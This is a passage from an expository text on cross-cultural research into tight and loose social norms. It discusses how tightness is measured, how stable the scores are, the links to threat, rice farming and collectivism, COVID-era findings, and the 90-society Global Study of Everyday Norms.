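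Norway may be a case of this kind, though the best evidence comes from neighbouring Sweden. In *Domain-specific tightness*, Eriksson, Hazin and colleagues (2022) started from the finding that people see Sweden as relatively tight, even though it is very permissive about sex and gender roles. They asked about six other areas of life and found that Sweden's reputation for being tighter than the United States rests on particular kinds of norm. If Norwegians are similar, a tourist who heard that Norway is tighter than Japan could be too careful about some things there and too careless about others.

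### How stable the scores are

Fieldwork from 2000–2003 is useful today only if the differences it found have lasted. The American constraint scores closely match those of 1974 (.92), but this is limited evidence because only eight situations appeared in both studies and the lists of behaviours differed. Americans ranked those eight in nearly the same order after three decades. A job interview was the most constrained both times and one's own bedroom the least, while the lift moved most, from second place to fourth. We can't tell from a correlation whether Americans had become stricter or more relaxed about all eight, and the comparison covers only one country.

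Researchers have since put the tightness statements to many more people. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* uses one such survey, of 22,863 people in 57 countries. The survey also relied mainly on students, but it added other samples in 31 of the countries and sampled students from several cities in 10.

*Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* gives tightness scores for 2023–2024, which allow a direct test of stability. For the 26 societies also in the 2011 study, counting the two German samples as one, the old and new scores correlate at about .67. Singapore, South Korea and Malaysia were near the top both times, and Brazil, Greece and Estonia were near the bottom. This correlation is respectable for a short questionnaire given to small city samples two decades apart, and it would be hard to explain if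 the original answers had been mostly noise. But the old scores explain less than half of the variation in the new ones, so a score from 2011 is a rough guide to a country's position today.

Norway and Ukraine are not among the 26, so two of the most striking scores have no retest in the newer data. Sweden is included, and it scored marginally higher than Japan (4.37 against 4.35 on the six-point scale). That makes it less likely that Norway's high score was an accident of who was sampled in Bergen.

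Pakistan changed the most. It had the highest score in 2011 but ranked only 15th of 26 in the newer survey, which sampled more than a thousand people there. Without Pakistan, the correlation between the old and new scores rises to about .76. Pakistanis may have come to see their country differently, or Hyderabad may have been unusual. But the scoring could explain much of the drop. The newer scores appear to be plain averages, without the earlier adjustment that raised the tightness scores of nations with harsh ratings. In the newer survey, Pakistanis rated everyday behaviour more harshly than people in any of the other 25 societies.

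## Strictness, agreement, punishment and conformity as separate things

"Tight" can refer to at least five properties, and researchers measure each one differently, so Pakistanis can judge everyday behaviour harshly and still see their country as only moderately tight.

| Property | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Perceived tightness | How far people agree with six statements about norms in their country |
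| Strictness | How inappropriate people rate a set of scenarios, on average |
| Agreement | How little people's answers differ from one another |
| Metanorms about punishment | How appropriate people find it to confront, avoid or gossip about an offender, or to do nothing |
| Conformity | How far people bring what they do or say into line with others |

The six statements touch on several of the other properties, since respondents say whether people in their country agree about what is appropriate, disapprove of offenders and comply with norms. But the answers are impressions, which can be wrong. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Michele Gelfand on Tight and Loose Cultures (Ep. 49)*, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted New Zealanders' rating of their country as one of the loosest, because he thought people there conform quite a lot. Gelfand replied that her study measured perceptions,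 and that New Zealanders shared the perception that their country was loose. Both could be right, since people who seldom want to stand out may conform closely and still feel free.

People's impressions may also be a poor guide to strictness. In the reanalysis, perceived tightness was almost unrelated to constraint without the adjustment for answering habits.

People who agree on how tight their country is can also want it to change in opposite directions. In *The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness*, Di Santo, Gelfand and colleagues (2022) asked 332 Italian students whether their country's norms were, for example, too rigid or too flexible. The average answer was 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers meant wanting more tightness. Students further to the political right tended to want more tightness (a correlation of .27).

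### How alike people are

Uz (2015), in *The Index of Cultural Tightness and Looseness Among 68 Countries*, proposed measuring tightness by how much people's answers vary within a country, rather than by asking them for their impressions of it. Uz reasoned that strong norms make people's values and behaviour similar, and so treated a small standard deviation, which means most people answered alike, as a sign of tightness.

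Agreement in this sense differs from strictness. Suppose half the people in one country rate swearing in a library 2 out of 5 and the other half rate it 3, while in another country half rate it 0 and half rate it 5. Both averages are 2.5, so the countries are equally strict. But the standard deviation is 0.5 in the first country and 2.5 in the second, where swearing in a library would appal half the people and not bother the rest. If everyone in a third country rated it 5, the standard deviation would be zero, and the country would be as tight as possible by this measure even though nobody there objects to the swearing.

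Strictness and agreement are still mathematically linked, because a country's average rating limits how much its ratings can vary. On a scale from 0 to 5, a country with an average of *m* cannot have a standard deviation above √(*m*(5 − *m*)). The limit is 2.5 when the average is 2.5, but only 1.5 when the average is 0.5. If almost everyone chooses the bottom of the scale, they must mostly agree. This may partly explain why answers to moral questions in the World Values Survey varied less in tighter nations, where people also judged more harshly.

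The reasoning behind the index also has a gap, because even if strong norms make people similar, so can other things, such as working in the same trade or having had the same schooling. Triandis thought that homogeneity causes tightness. Testing that claim requires measuring the two separately, because an index that equates them makes the claim true by definition.

Uz built three indices: one domain-specific, one general, and one that combined the two. The combined index was the most valid, and also did better than a measure based on people's perceptions. In *Cross-validation of cultural tightness and looseness measures*, Uz then compared agreement about moral values with a measure based mainly on state laws and religiosity, and found a high correlation across regional divisions of the United States. This comparison covered a small number of regions in one country, and neither measure was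 the six-statement scale.

Measures of agreement and perceived tightness can rank countries differently. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* compared the two in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal. Portugal scored 7.8 on perceived tightness in the 33-nation survey and Estonia scored 2.6, but on Uz's index, which measures agreement, Estonia was the tightest of the four countries and Portugal the loosest. Estonians may hold similar views but put little pressure on each other to keep them.

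Comparing two countries can't show how closely the measures agree overall, but it does give a reason not to swap one for the other. Researchers still tend to treat them as interchangeable. Wilson and Calanchini (2026), for instance, cite both as evidence that nations vary in tightness. The choice of measure can also affect conclusions. According to PsyPost's *Study explores how cultural tightness shapes personality and political beliefs*, the links one research team found between tightness and personality depended heavily on how it measured tightness.

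### Which punishments people approve of

People may imagine that bystanders in a tight society tell offenders off. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) tested whether people in tight countries approve of this more. They used the same survey of 22,863 people, mostly students, that supplied newer tightness scores.

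Respondents considered ten scenarios. In one, an animated figure used up a resource that belonged to everyone. Four involved out-of-place behaviour, such as singing in a library or sleeping in a restaurant. The remaining five described possible overreactions, such as a man physically attacking someone who had insulted his mother. For each scenario, people rated the act and then four responses to it: making an angry remark, gossiping about the offender, avoiding him in future and doing nothing. The researchers measured approval of physical confrontation separately, from two of the overreaction scenarios.

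| Response | Average approval (0–5) | Correlation with tightness | Correlation with individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | −.30 | .48 |
| Angry remark | 2.61 | −.05 | −.37 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | −.16 | .43 |
| Avoiding the offender | 2.02 | .37 | −.37 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | .50 | −.61 |

People in tighter countries approved more of physical confrontation and avoidance, and less of doing nothing. But they were no more approving of angry remarks and, if anything, slightly less approving of gossip. So you can learn almost nothing about a country's tightness from whether its people approve of scolding a man who sings in a library.

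The correlations may be somewhat distorted. As in the 33-nation survey, the researchers subtracted each person's average appropriateness rating from that person's tightness answers, and they adjusted the approval ratings for the same average. Everyone's approval ratings then had the same average, so the adjustment can't have inflated all the correlations, but it could have raised some and lowered others.

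Approval of one sanction also doesn't imply approval of the rest. After adjusting for how people rated doing nothing, those in countries with higher approval of physical confrontation tended to approve more of avoidance (a correlation of .56) but less of gossip (−.72). The adjustment makes such correlations somewhat too negative, though probably not enough to produce a correlation of −.72. In richer countries, approval of gossip tended to be higher (.58) and approval of physical confrontation lower (−.67). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that gossip may partly replace harsher sanctions as countries become richer, although a survey at one point in time can't show such a change.

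Strictness and punishment are related, but again the relationship depends on the type of punishment. Within almost every country, the less acceptable people found an act, the more they approved of an angry remark in response (an average correlation of −.77 across the ten scenarios). Countries where people rated homosexuality, divorce, abortion and suicide as more justifiable tended to approve less of physical confrontation (−.76) but more of gossip (.54). Part of this link may arise because both measures are judgements of how acceptable acts are.

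People can also agree that an act is wrong without wanting anyone to object. The researchers chose the out-of-place behaviours because people in many countries had disapproved of them in an earlier study. Yet the most approved response was to do nothing in 31 of the 57 countries and to make an angry remark in the other 26. These were minor breaches, and people approved less of doing nothing when they thought an act was worse.

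The ratings seem to be related to what people do. In countries where people approved more of a sanction, they also reported using it more, with correlations between .40 and .60. However, both approval and use were self-reported, and the samples came from cities with universities.

Evidence from China also suggests that norms and their enforcement can vary separately. Leng and colleagues tested the six statements about the country and a similar questionnaire about people's own lives. Answers to the personal questionnaire, from 2,385 people, fitted two dimensions much better than one: how clear and structured the expectations on them were, and how closely others monitored and punished them. Answers about the country fitted a single dimension, but only one of the four remaining statements concerned disapproval, so a separate dimension for sanctions could hardly have appeared.

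### Do people in tight nations conform more?

People sometimes do things they disapprove of, and their approval of punishment doesn't show whether they conform. Eriksson and colleagues knew of no data from outside the laboratory on how well different sanctions get people to comply.

*Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, published in 2026, used experimental data to test conformity. If people in tight nations are more attentive to norms, telling them what others think and do should influence them more. The researchers combined data on 16,089 people in 42 countries, from a larger experiment on climate change, with the tightness scores from the 57-society survey.

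Participants read one of three messages at random, or an unrelated passage from *Great Expectations*. One message described growing concern about climate change. Another said that most people were reducing their carbon footprints and invited the reader to join in. For the third, participants guessed what share of their compatriots considered climate change a global emergency, and then learned the true figure, which was nearly always a large majority. (Where no national figure existed, they saw one for the region.)

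Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a message about eating less meat and dairy. They could also sort up to eight pages of numbers, a dull task that earned a donated tree for each page. The sorting task was the only measure of what people did rather than what they thought or intended.

The table below shows how much larger each message's effect was in a tight nation (one standard deviation above average tightness) than in a loose one (one standard deviation below). The two are about half a point apart on the tightness scale, so the figures are about half the published coefficients, which are for a full point.

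| Message | Belief (0–100) | Policy support (0–100) | Sharing (percentage points) | Pages sorted (0–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern is growing | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.5 | −0.01 |
| Join in | +2.4 | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.05 |
| What compatriots believe | −2.7 | −2.3 | −1.5 | −0.29 |

Three of the twelve differences were statistically significant: the two effects on belief that were larger than 2 points, and the effect of compatriots' beliefs on policy support. Two of these went against the hypothesis, and none remained significant after correcting for running twelve tests. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit there being no difference with how well they fit there being some difference. All twelve favoured no difference, by factors ranging from 3 to 85. Bayes factors depend on how large a difference the researchers considered plausible beforehand, but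 the ordinary confidence intervals also rule out large effects. For the message about growing concern, the difference in belief was probably no more than about 2 points in either direction.

The main weakness of the test is that the messages had little effect for tightness to amplify. None of them significantly raised belief on average, and the invitation to join in slightly reduced the number of pages people sorted. Willingness to share is a better test, because the message about growing concern raised it by 7 percentage points and the invitation to join in raised it by 5. Neither effect varied significantly with tightness, but the confidence intervals extend about 5 points either way, so the effects could be twice as large in tight nations as in loose ones.

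Another possibility is that people in tight nations already knew what their compatriots thought, so had less to learn. The researchers checked this for the message about compatriots' beliefs by allowing for how accurate people's guesses were, and the result did not change.

The setting matters more for what the experiment shows about tightness. Participants read a message on a screen, and no neighbour or colleague would find out whether they went along with it. The theory of tightness concerns pressure from people who notice a breach and may punish it. The results are good evidence against the idea that people in tight nations are generally easier to sway with information about norms, but much weaker evidence on whether a Singaporean is more careful than a Dutch person when others are watching. Climate change is also an unusual subject, since it divides people politically and many expect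 governments and companies to deal with it.

The researchers repeated the analysis with Uz's index, which was available for 51 of the countries in the larger experiment. They found only one significant difference, which went against the hypothesis and disappeared when they controlled for characteristics such as age and income. So agreement within a country predicted how much these messages influenced people no better than perceived tightness did.

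### Tightness and collectivism

Collectivism, the strength of people's ties to their in-groups, was only moderately correlated with tightness in the studies described so far. The 57-society survey suggests that the two also relate differently to punishment. People in collectivist countries (those low in individualism) approved more of angry remarks and less of gossip, while tightness was only weakly related to either. The confidence intervals for angry remarks are wide and overlap, so that contrast is tentative. But people approved more of physical confrontation and avoidance in tight countries and in collectivist ones.

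Eriksson and colleagues offer an explanation for gossip based on collectivism. Where social networks overlap, a person who complains about an offender is likely to be talking to the offender's cousin or friend, which makes gossip awkward. People who move in separate circles can complain more safely.

It is hard to separate the effects of tightness and collectivism by comparing a few countries. In *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023) surveyed 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China about uncivil behaviour. Chinese respondents were more likely than British ones to see the offenders as immoral and to try to control them. The researchers attributed this to collectivism, but tightness or many other differences between the three countries could also explain it.

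### When personal values stop predicting behaviour

Elster and Gelfand (2021), in *When guiding principles do not guide*, compared more countries and controlled for individualism–collectivism. They hypothesised that people act on their values where norms are weak, and do what others expect where norms are strong. This applies Mischel's idea about strong situations to values and whole nations.

The researchers used World Values Survey data on 38,924 people in 24 nations. In loose cultures, people who cared more about the welfare of others and of nature were more involved in civic life and did more for the environment. People who cared more about tradition, conformity and security were more religious in their behaviour. Both links were significantly weaker in tight cultures and almost disappeared there. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for individualism–collectivism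 or for national income, so collectivism is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

If one neighbour is devout and another is indifferent to religion, only the devout one goes to services in a loose culture. In a tight culture where people expect attendance, both go, so nobody can tell from their attendance which of them believes.

The finding is correlational, and 24 nations is a small sample for comparing cultures. If people in tight nations understood the questions about values less consistently, that measurement error could make the links between values and behaviour look weaker there. The data also can't show whether norms took the place of values, because many other things, such as money or habit, could have influenced behaviour instead.

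An experimental follow-up supports only part of the hypothesis. Elster and Ron (2025), in *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values*, prompted people with either personal values or social norms and looked at the effect on environmental behaviour. They measured cultural tightness in one study (762 people) and manipulated it in another (564 people). As they expected, only values had an effect in loose contexts. Both norms and values had an effect in tight contexts, where they had not expected values to matter.

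Values may therefore still matter in tight cultures when something brings them to mind. The effect of norms is also hard to reconcile with the 42-country experiment, in which tightness did not reliably strengthen the influence of norms. One difference is that the larger experiment gave everyone in a country the same tightness score, while Elster and Ron manipulated tightness in one of their studies. In both of their studies, though, the effects appeared only in people's intentions, not in their overt behaviour.

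## Why some societies are tighter than others

Gelfand and her co-authors explain differences in tightness mainly by threat. They argue that people are more likely to survive floods, famines, epidemics and invasions if they act together, and that strong norms and reliable sanctions get them to do so. Societies that often face such threats therefore become tight, while safer ones can be loose.

In a village below a river that floods every few years, each household might maintain its own stretch of the embankment. One neglected stretch can ruin everyone, so people have good reason to watch their neighbours and punish slackers. In a village on a hill, a household that neglects its fence mostly harms itself, so the neighbours can leave it alone.

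A society that needs strong norms may not develop them. Villagers who rely on an embankment, for example, might fail to agree on how to look after it before the river washes it away. The usual explanation of how need leads to stronger norms is evolutionary. Winkler's *Shocks and Norm Adherence* describes the idea that when disaster strikes a whole group, selection favours traits that help its members cooperate, including a stronger tendency to follow existing norms.

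It is also unclear why danger from a river would make people stricter about something unrelated, such as singing in the street. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that frightened people may rely on all kinds of norms to decide what is safe. Enforcing norms unrelated to the danger may also strengthen a general habit of following norms, which helps when people need to follow one that is related to it.

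### Threats and tightness across nations

Gelfand and her co-authors compared the tightness scores from their 33-nation survey with records of past and present threats. After controlling for national wealth, they found these correlations, among others:

| Threat | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | .77 |
| Tuberculosis | .61 |
| Food deprivation | .52 |
| Disasters such as floods, cyclones and droughts | .47 |
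| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | .41 |
| Historical prevalence of disease-causing organisms | .36 |

Crowding counts as a threat because it can bring disorder and disease. Controlling for wealth matters because poor countries have more hunger and tuberculosis, and poverty might make societies tight for some other reason. But such a control normally assumes a straight-line relationship between wealth and tightness. *Social Justice and Social Order* found a curved one, with the richest nations in the middle of the tightness scale, so the control may not remove all of wealth's influence.

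The correlation of .77 seems to rest on only about eleven nations, judging by its published significance level (P = .01), so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about .3 to above .9. National population density in 2000 correlated with tightness at only .31, which was not statistically significant. The six correlations in the table also amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, because a country where many people go hungry will probably have more tuberculosis too.

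The adjustment for answering habits could also distort the relationship between tightness scores and threat. If people in threatened countries judge everyday behaviour more harshly, the adjustment would make the scores correlate with threat even if perceived tightness did not. Threat might then explain how strictly people judge behaviour rather than how tight they think their country is.

Some countries don't fit the pattern, which is to be expected with a correlation of .41. Ukraine lost millions of people to famine and war in the twentieth century but had the lowest tightness score of all, and Israel, which has fought several of its neighbours, was also among the loosest. Gelfand and her co-authors say the relationship is only probabilistic, because societies can find other ways to cope with danger.

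Tight norms can't cause cyclones, so reverse causation is unlikely to explain the correlation between disasters and tightness. It could explain the correlation with territorial threats, if a rigid, well-drilled state is more likely to come into conflict with its neighbours. A third factor could also cause both threat and tightness, and correlations alone can't rule this out.

### A simulation of norms under threat

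Roos, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *Societal threat and cultural variation in the strength of social norms*, used a computer simulation to see whether selection could turn threat into strong norms. The simulated individuals, called agents, live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, where each site has four neighbours. The grid starts empty, and each round has the same steps:

1. A new agent with a random strategy appears on an empty site.
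2. Every agent receives 30 units of income, minus the level of threat.
3. Each agent plays four games with others. After each game it can pay half a unit to fine another player one and a half units.
4. An agent's total income sets its chance of reproducing. If it reproduces, a copy of it appears on an empty neighbouring site.
5. Each agent has a one-in-ten chance of switching to a random strategy, and then a one-in-ten chance of dying.

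Reproduction need not mean having children. It can also stand for people copying the habits of those who do well.

In the first version, the agents play a public goods game. Each agent either puts one unit into a common pot or keeps it. The pot triples, and the agents share it equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only three quarters of the unit it put in, so each agent does best by keeping its unit, although all four would gain if they all contributed.

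Some agents always contribute, some never do, and opportunists contribute only when it benefits them. Each agent also punishes free-riders (those who keep their unit), contributors, everybody or nobody. Because agents know how their neighbours punish, an opportunist contributes if more neighbours punish free-riders than punish contributors. Roos and colleagues count a norm as strong if most agents contribute and many punish free-riders.

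The second version is a coordination game, in which two agents gain by making the same choice, just as drivers gain by keeping to the same side of the road. Either side works, and nobody is tempted to cheat.

Threat has its effect through the formula that turns income into a chance of reproducing. With a total income of *p*, the chance is 1 − *e*^(−0.1*p*), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Roos and colleagues compare an agent whose four partners all follow the norm, which earns 8 units from the coordination game, with one whose partners choose at random, which can expect 4. Their formula gives these chances:

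| Level of threat | Partners choose at random | Partners follow the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .91 (income of 24) | .94 (income of 28) |
| 32 | .18 (income of 2) | .45 (income of 6) |

Agents that coordinate gain the same 4 extra units in both rows. This makes them about 3 per cent more likely to reproduce under low threat, and two and a half times as likely under high threat. Almost any strategy therefore survives when threat is low. When threat is high, clusters of agents that enforce the norm spread, because the opportunists around them comply and they all benefit.

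In both games, more agents followed the norm, and more enforced it, at higher levels of threat. When Roos and colleagues suddenly raised the threat from 5 to 25, norms strengthened quickly. When they lowered it, norms weakened more gradually. Punishment was essential, since without it only about half of the agents' actions were cooperative.

As Roos and colleagues point out, the result depends on each extra unit of income mattering less than the one before. That assumption is reasonable, since the first meal of the day does more for people than the fifth. A bigger problem is that threat in the simulation is just a loss of income. Cutting everyone's income from 30 units to 10 would have the same effect as a threat of 20, so the model also predicts that poor societies will be tight. But tightness had almost no relation to national wealth in the 33-nation survey.

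The simulation may leave out what distinguishes a flood from poverty, which is that people can prevent a flood by working together. Its agents lose the same amount to threat however well they cooperate. They also have only one norm, so the simulation can't show whether people who become strict about embankments also become strict about singing.

### Rice and wheat

People may need to coordinate to grow food as well as to survive danger. *Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide* (Talhelm and English, 2020) traces tight norms to rice farming. Before modern machinery, a hectare of paddy rice took about twice as much labour as a hectare of wheat, so rice farmers took turns working in each other's fields. In one Chinese village, a household that couldn't return the labour it had received had to hire workers to do it, though hired workers were expensive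 and careless.

Paddy rice also stands in water, and in some villages everyone had to flood and drain their fields at the same time because of how the channels worked. The channels needed regular dredging too, and farmers near Shanghai kept records of who was supposed to help and punished those who didn't turn up. Wheat farmers could often rely on rain, which required no agreement with their neighbours.

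To test the idea, Talhelm and English reanalysed an existing survey of 11,662 people in China's 31 provinces. Provinces that traditionally grew rice had tighter norms, with a correlation of .20, or .33 after accounting for wealth and urbanisation. Economic development was a stronger predictor (.59). Urbanisation seemed to go with tighter norms, but after they accounted for wealth, it went with looser ones. Wealth and urbanisation were so closely correlated across provinces (.89) that estimates of their separate effects are unreliable.

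Northern and southern China differ in many ways besides rice, so Talhelm and English also compared ten provinces along the border between the two crops. Jiangsu, for example, devotes 60 per cent of its farmland to rice, while neighbouring Shandong devotes only 2 per cent. The correlation between rice farming and tight norms in these provinces was .43, at least as high as in the whole country. But ten provinces is a very small sample for an analysis that also has to account for wealth, urbanisation and the amount of farmland.

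Tight norms probably didn't come first and lead people to grow rice. Talhelm and English checked this with estimates of where soil and climate suit the crop, which farmers can't choose. Provinces suited to rice also had tighter norms (.29).

Rice farming also predicted tightness across 32 of the nations in Gelfand's data, with a correlation of .51. An index of seven threats, including disease, war and natural disasters, remained a significant predictor alongside rice farming. When Talhelm and English added wealth and urbanisation, rice farming remained significant but the threat index did not (P = .177), although its coefficient was still 0.04, down from 0.07. An analysis of only 32 nations can't reliably show which of four related causes matters.

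Rice farming may account for some of the evidence that threat makes societies tighter. Paddy fields feed more people per hectare than wheat fields, so some nations may have been crowded in 1500 because they grew rice. The two explanations are compatible, since a village may have both a dangerous river and shared irrigation channels. In both cases people become strict because one person's carelessness can seriously harm everyone else.

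The evidence that rice farming can affect collectivism is stronger. *What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat* describes a natural experiment in which people did not choose their crop. According to Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle*, the rice farmers were more collectivistic than the wheat farmers a few generations later, though the gap was smaller than the one between southern and northern China. Collectivism and tightness are only moderately correlated, so this finding makes a link between rice and tight norms more plausible but does not establish it.

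### Nations are not independent cases

Comparisons between nations usually treat each one as a separate test of a theory, even though some nations are historically related. Australia, New Zealand and the United States, for example, share a language and a history of British settlement, and all three scored as looser than average. If their looseness has a common origin, they are closer to one test than to three.

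Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, used the relatedness of nations' languages as a sign of shared cultural ancestry. Across 57 nations, those with related languages tended to be similar in tightness. Geographic closeness made no difference once they accounted for ancestry.

They then simulated data for 236 nations in which one variable had no effect on the other. An ordinary regression should find a false link about 5 per cent of the time. When nations with shared ancestry strongly resembled each other on both variables, the rate rose to as much as 36 per cent. When nearby nations did, it rose to as much as 77 per cent.

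Tightness seems to follow ancestry rather than geography, so the lower of these figures is more relevant. It applies most clearly to threats that also follow ancestry. Shared ancestry may be less of a problem in the case of cyclones, which depend on oceans and coastlines, although peoples with related languages often live near one another and suffer the same storms.

Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed 12 published correlations, including one from the 33-nation study. After they controlled for the connections between nations, six of the 12 were compatible with no relationship. Four of the six correlations on cultural values, the group that included tightness, remained, a larger share than among those on economic development. But the reanalysis left out most of the correlations between threat and tightness, and the result for one correlation can't show whether the others would remain.

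Claims about disease need particular caution. Claessens and colleagues cite another reanalysis in which many well-known links between disease and political attitudes or institutions no longer held after similar controls. The rice correlation across nations faces the same objection, because much of the world's paddy rice grows in a few parts of Asia whose peoples have influenced one another for centuries. Comparing provinces within China avoids differences in national government and language, but neighbouring provinces aren't independent either.

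One way to reduce the problem is to choose societies that have little to do with each other. Anthropologists designed the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies, to avoid including closely related ones. In *Tight and Loose Cultures*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Gelfand said her team had replicated the link between threat and tightness in traditional societies from this sample. She said they had also found that the American states with the most disasters and disease were the tightest.

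In *A global analysis of cultural tightness in non-industrial societies*, Jackson, Gelfand and Ember (2020) tested a broader version of the theory. They expected scarce resources, warfare and growing social complexity to make societies tighter, in the case of complexity because it makes cooperation harder. Boldt had complained that earlier writers confused tightness with complexity, and treating complexity as a possible cause keeps the two separate. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* lists this study among those supporting a link between tightness and a history of threat.

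Researchers can't send questionnaires to most of these societies, so they score them from anthropologists' accounts. For *Ecological and cultural factors underlying the global distribution of prejudice*, which covered 47 societies from the sample, trained assistants read the accounts and rated tightness from 1 to 4 in six areas of life, including marriage, sexuality and funerals. The six ratings tended to go together, which suggests that tightness was fairly general in these societies. But an assistant who had formed an impression of a society as stern might have given it high ratings in every area. An assistant who had just read about a society's warfare might also have been more likely to see discipline in its weddings.

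### What happens when a threat arrives

Following the same societies over time avoids many of these problems, because each can be compared with its own past. Experiments avoid more of them, because the researcher controls the threat. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a long-term online experiment that Szekely and co-workers published in 2021, in which a risk of collective loss strengthened norms about cooperation. This is good evidence that a threat can strengthen a norm that helps people deal with it, but it doesn't show whether the participants would also have become stricter about anything else.

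COVID-19 allowed a much larger test. Andrighetto and colleagues compared two rounds of their survey, one from before the pandemic and one from early in it, which together included 30,431 people. Before examining the data, they registered predictions that people would see their countries as tighter, approve more of punishment and punish more often.

None of the three predictions came true. Average tightness fell very slightly, from 1.90 to 1.81. The change was not significant in 35 countries, while seven became looser and one became tighter. People punished slightly less often. Their approval of punishment hardly changed overall, although they approved a little more of avoiding offenders and a little less of gossip. Their judgments of the five breaches in the survey showed no consistent change.

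Hand washing was the exception. Andrighetto and colleagues listed six occasions, such as before a meal and after shaking hands, and asked on which of them people should wash their hands. The average number of occasions chosen rose from 4.07 to 4.50, with increases in 41 of the 42 countries with usable data. The increase was greatest for the occasions that people thought relevant to COVID-19.

Countries where people were more afraid of the virus tended to show a larger increase in hand-washing norms and a larger fall in tightness. Andrighetto and colleagues had predicted the opposite for tightness. The strictness of a government's measures made no detectable difference to either change.

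The rise in hand washing may not be entirely a change in norms. In the spring of 2020, health authorities everywhere were telling people to wash their hands. Someone who says people should wash after a handshake may mean only that it is prudent, and may not expect others to do it or mind if they don't.

Andrighetto and colleagues don't think their results refute the threat theory. One possibility they raise is that culture changes too slowly to shift in a few months. National tightness scores from 2000–2003 and 2019 correlated .89 in their data, which suggests that tightness rarely changes quickly. The correlation with the 2023–2024 scores was lower, possibly because the scoring was different. In the simulation, norms strengthened soon after the threat rose, but a round doesn't correspond to any particular length of time.

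They also suggest that a virus may work differently from an earthquake or an invasion, because people can't see it. Early in the pandemic, uncertainty led some people to panic and hoard, and one way to help was to keep apart. When everyone is at home, it is harder to build solidarity or notice who is breaking the rules.

Their most interesting suggestion is that each threat tightens the norms that help people deal with it. Epidemics would make people stricter about hygiene, and earthquakes would make them stricter about helping their neighbours. A society that faced many kinds of danger over the centuries would become strict about many things and so look tight overall. This fits both the hand-washing results and the collective-risk experiment, whereas the idea that threats tighten all norms fits only the experiment.

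If they are right, the kinds of dangers a country has faced matter as well as the number. A long history of epidemics would give us reason to expect strict rules about washing before a meal, but little reason to expect strict rules about singing in a library.

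## Everyday norms compared across 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms, probably the largest survey of its kind, compared 90 societies one scenario at a time. Researchers need this level of detail if a country can be strict about hygiene and relaxed about singing. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* that people around the world largely agree about which everyday acts are out of place. The differences that remain depend on why people object to an act, so one society can be more permissive than another about kissing but less permissive about noise.

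### How the survey worked

Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people answered the survey in one of 41 translations. The team reused all 12 behaviours and 10 of the 15 situations from the 33-nation survey and added three behaviours: resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. This gave 150 scenarios, such as eating at a party or flirting at a funeral. Respondents rated each on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, which the team coded from −2.5 to 2.5. An average above zero means people approve on balance.

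Each person rated a random selection of the 150 scenarios, because rating all of them would be tedious. The typical scenario received 54 ratings in each society. In later work that tested language models on these data, Eriksson and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of the variation between societies in a scenario's average rating comes from chance in who answered. A small gap between two societies on one scenario may therefore be due to chance, but averages over many scenarios are less affected by it.

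Local researchers recruited people through email, social media, survey companies and other means. The respondents' average age was 27, and 58 per cent were women. Of those whose status the team knew, about 70 per cent were students.

Nearly four in ten respondents did not pass the attention checks, and the share varied greatly between societies. People who click at random pull a country's averages towards the middle of the scale, which makes the country look lenient about bad behaviour and severe about good behaviour. The team repeated its main analyses without these respondents and got similar results.

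Some local researchers also had to leave out questions to meet ethics requirements. The Saudi survey did not ask about kissing, and the Kuwaiti survey did not ask about kissing or flirting. If people in these countries are unusually strict about these behaviors, the data understate how much societies differ over them.

No representative survey covers talking on buses around the world, so Eriksson and colleagues checked their samples on other questions, comparing the answers with those of nationally representative samples in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Using all the data, they report correlations across societies of .85 for belief in God, .74 for views on gender equality and .73 for acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. The samples therefore put countries in roughly the right order on these values. The correlations can't show whether the levels were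 right, because they would be just as high if students everywhere were more liberal than their compatriots by the same amount.

### What people agree on

When the scenarios are ordered by their worldwide average rating, every society's ratings shift in the same way from disapproval to approval. The worldwide averages run from about −2 to about 2, a spread of some 4 points. Societies differ much less. The team's statistical model predicts that the average rating over all scenarios is only about 0.9 points higher in Sweden than in Ethiopia, the two societies furthest apart in the moral values that best explain the differences between societies.

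Kimmo Eriksson, who led the study, points out in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* that people all over the world disapprove of listening to music on headphones at a funeral but approve of it in the street. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the team's account for general readers, adds that behaviour that seems inappropriate in rural Bangladesh typically seems inappropriate in urban Australia too. This may be true, but the samples were mostly students, so they are weaker evidence about villages than about universities.

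The choice of scenarios probably makes societies appear to agree more than they do. Almost anyone can tell, without local knowledge, that shouting at a funeral is worse than talking in a park, and a grid with many such easy comparisons will produce similar rankings everywhere. The behaviours also had to make sense in every country, so the grid leaves out acts that matter a great deal in some places and not at all in others, such as wearing shoes indoors or passing food with the left hand.

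### Vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless

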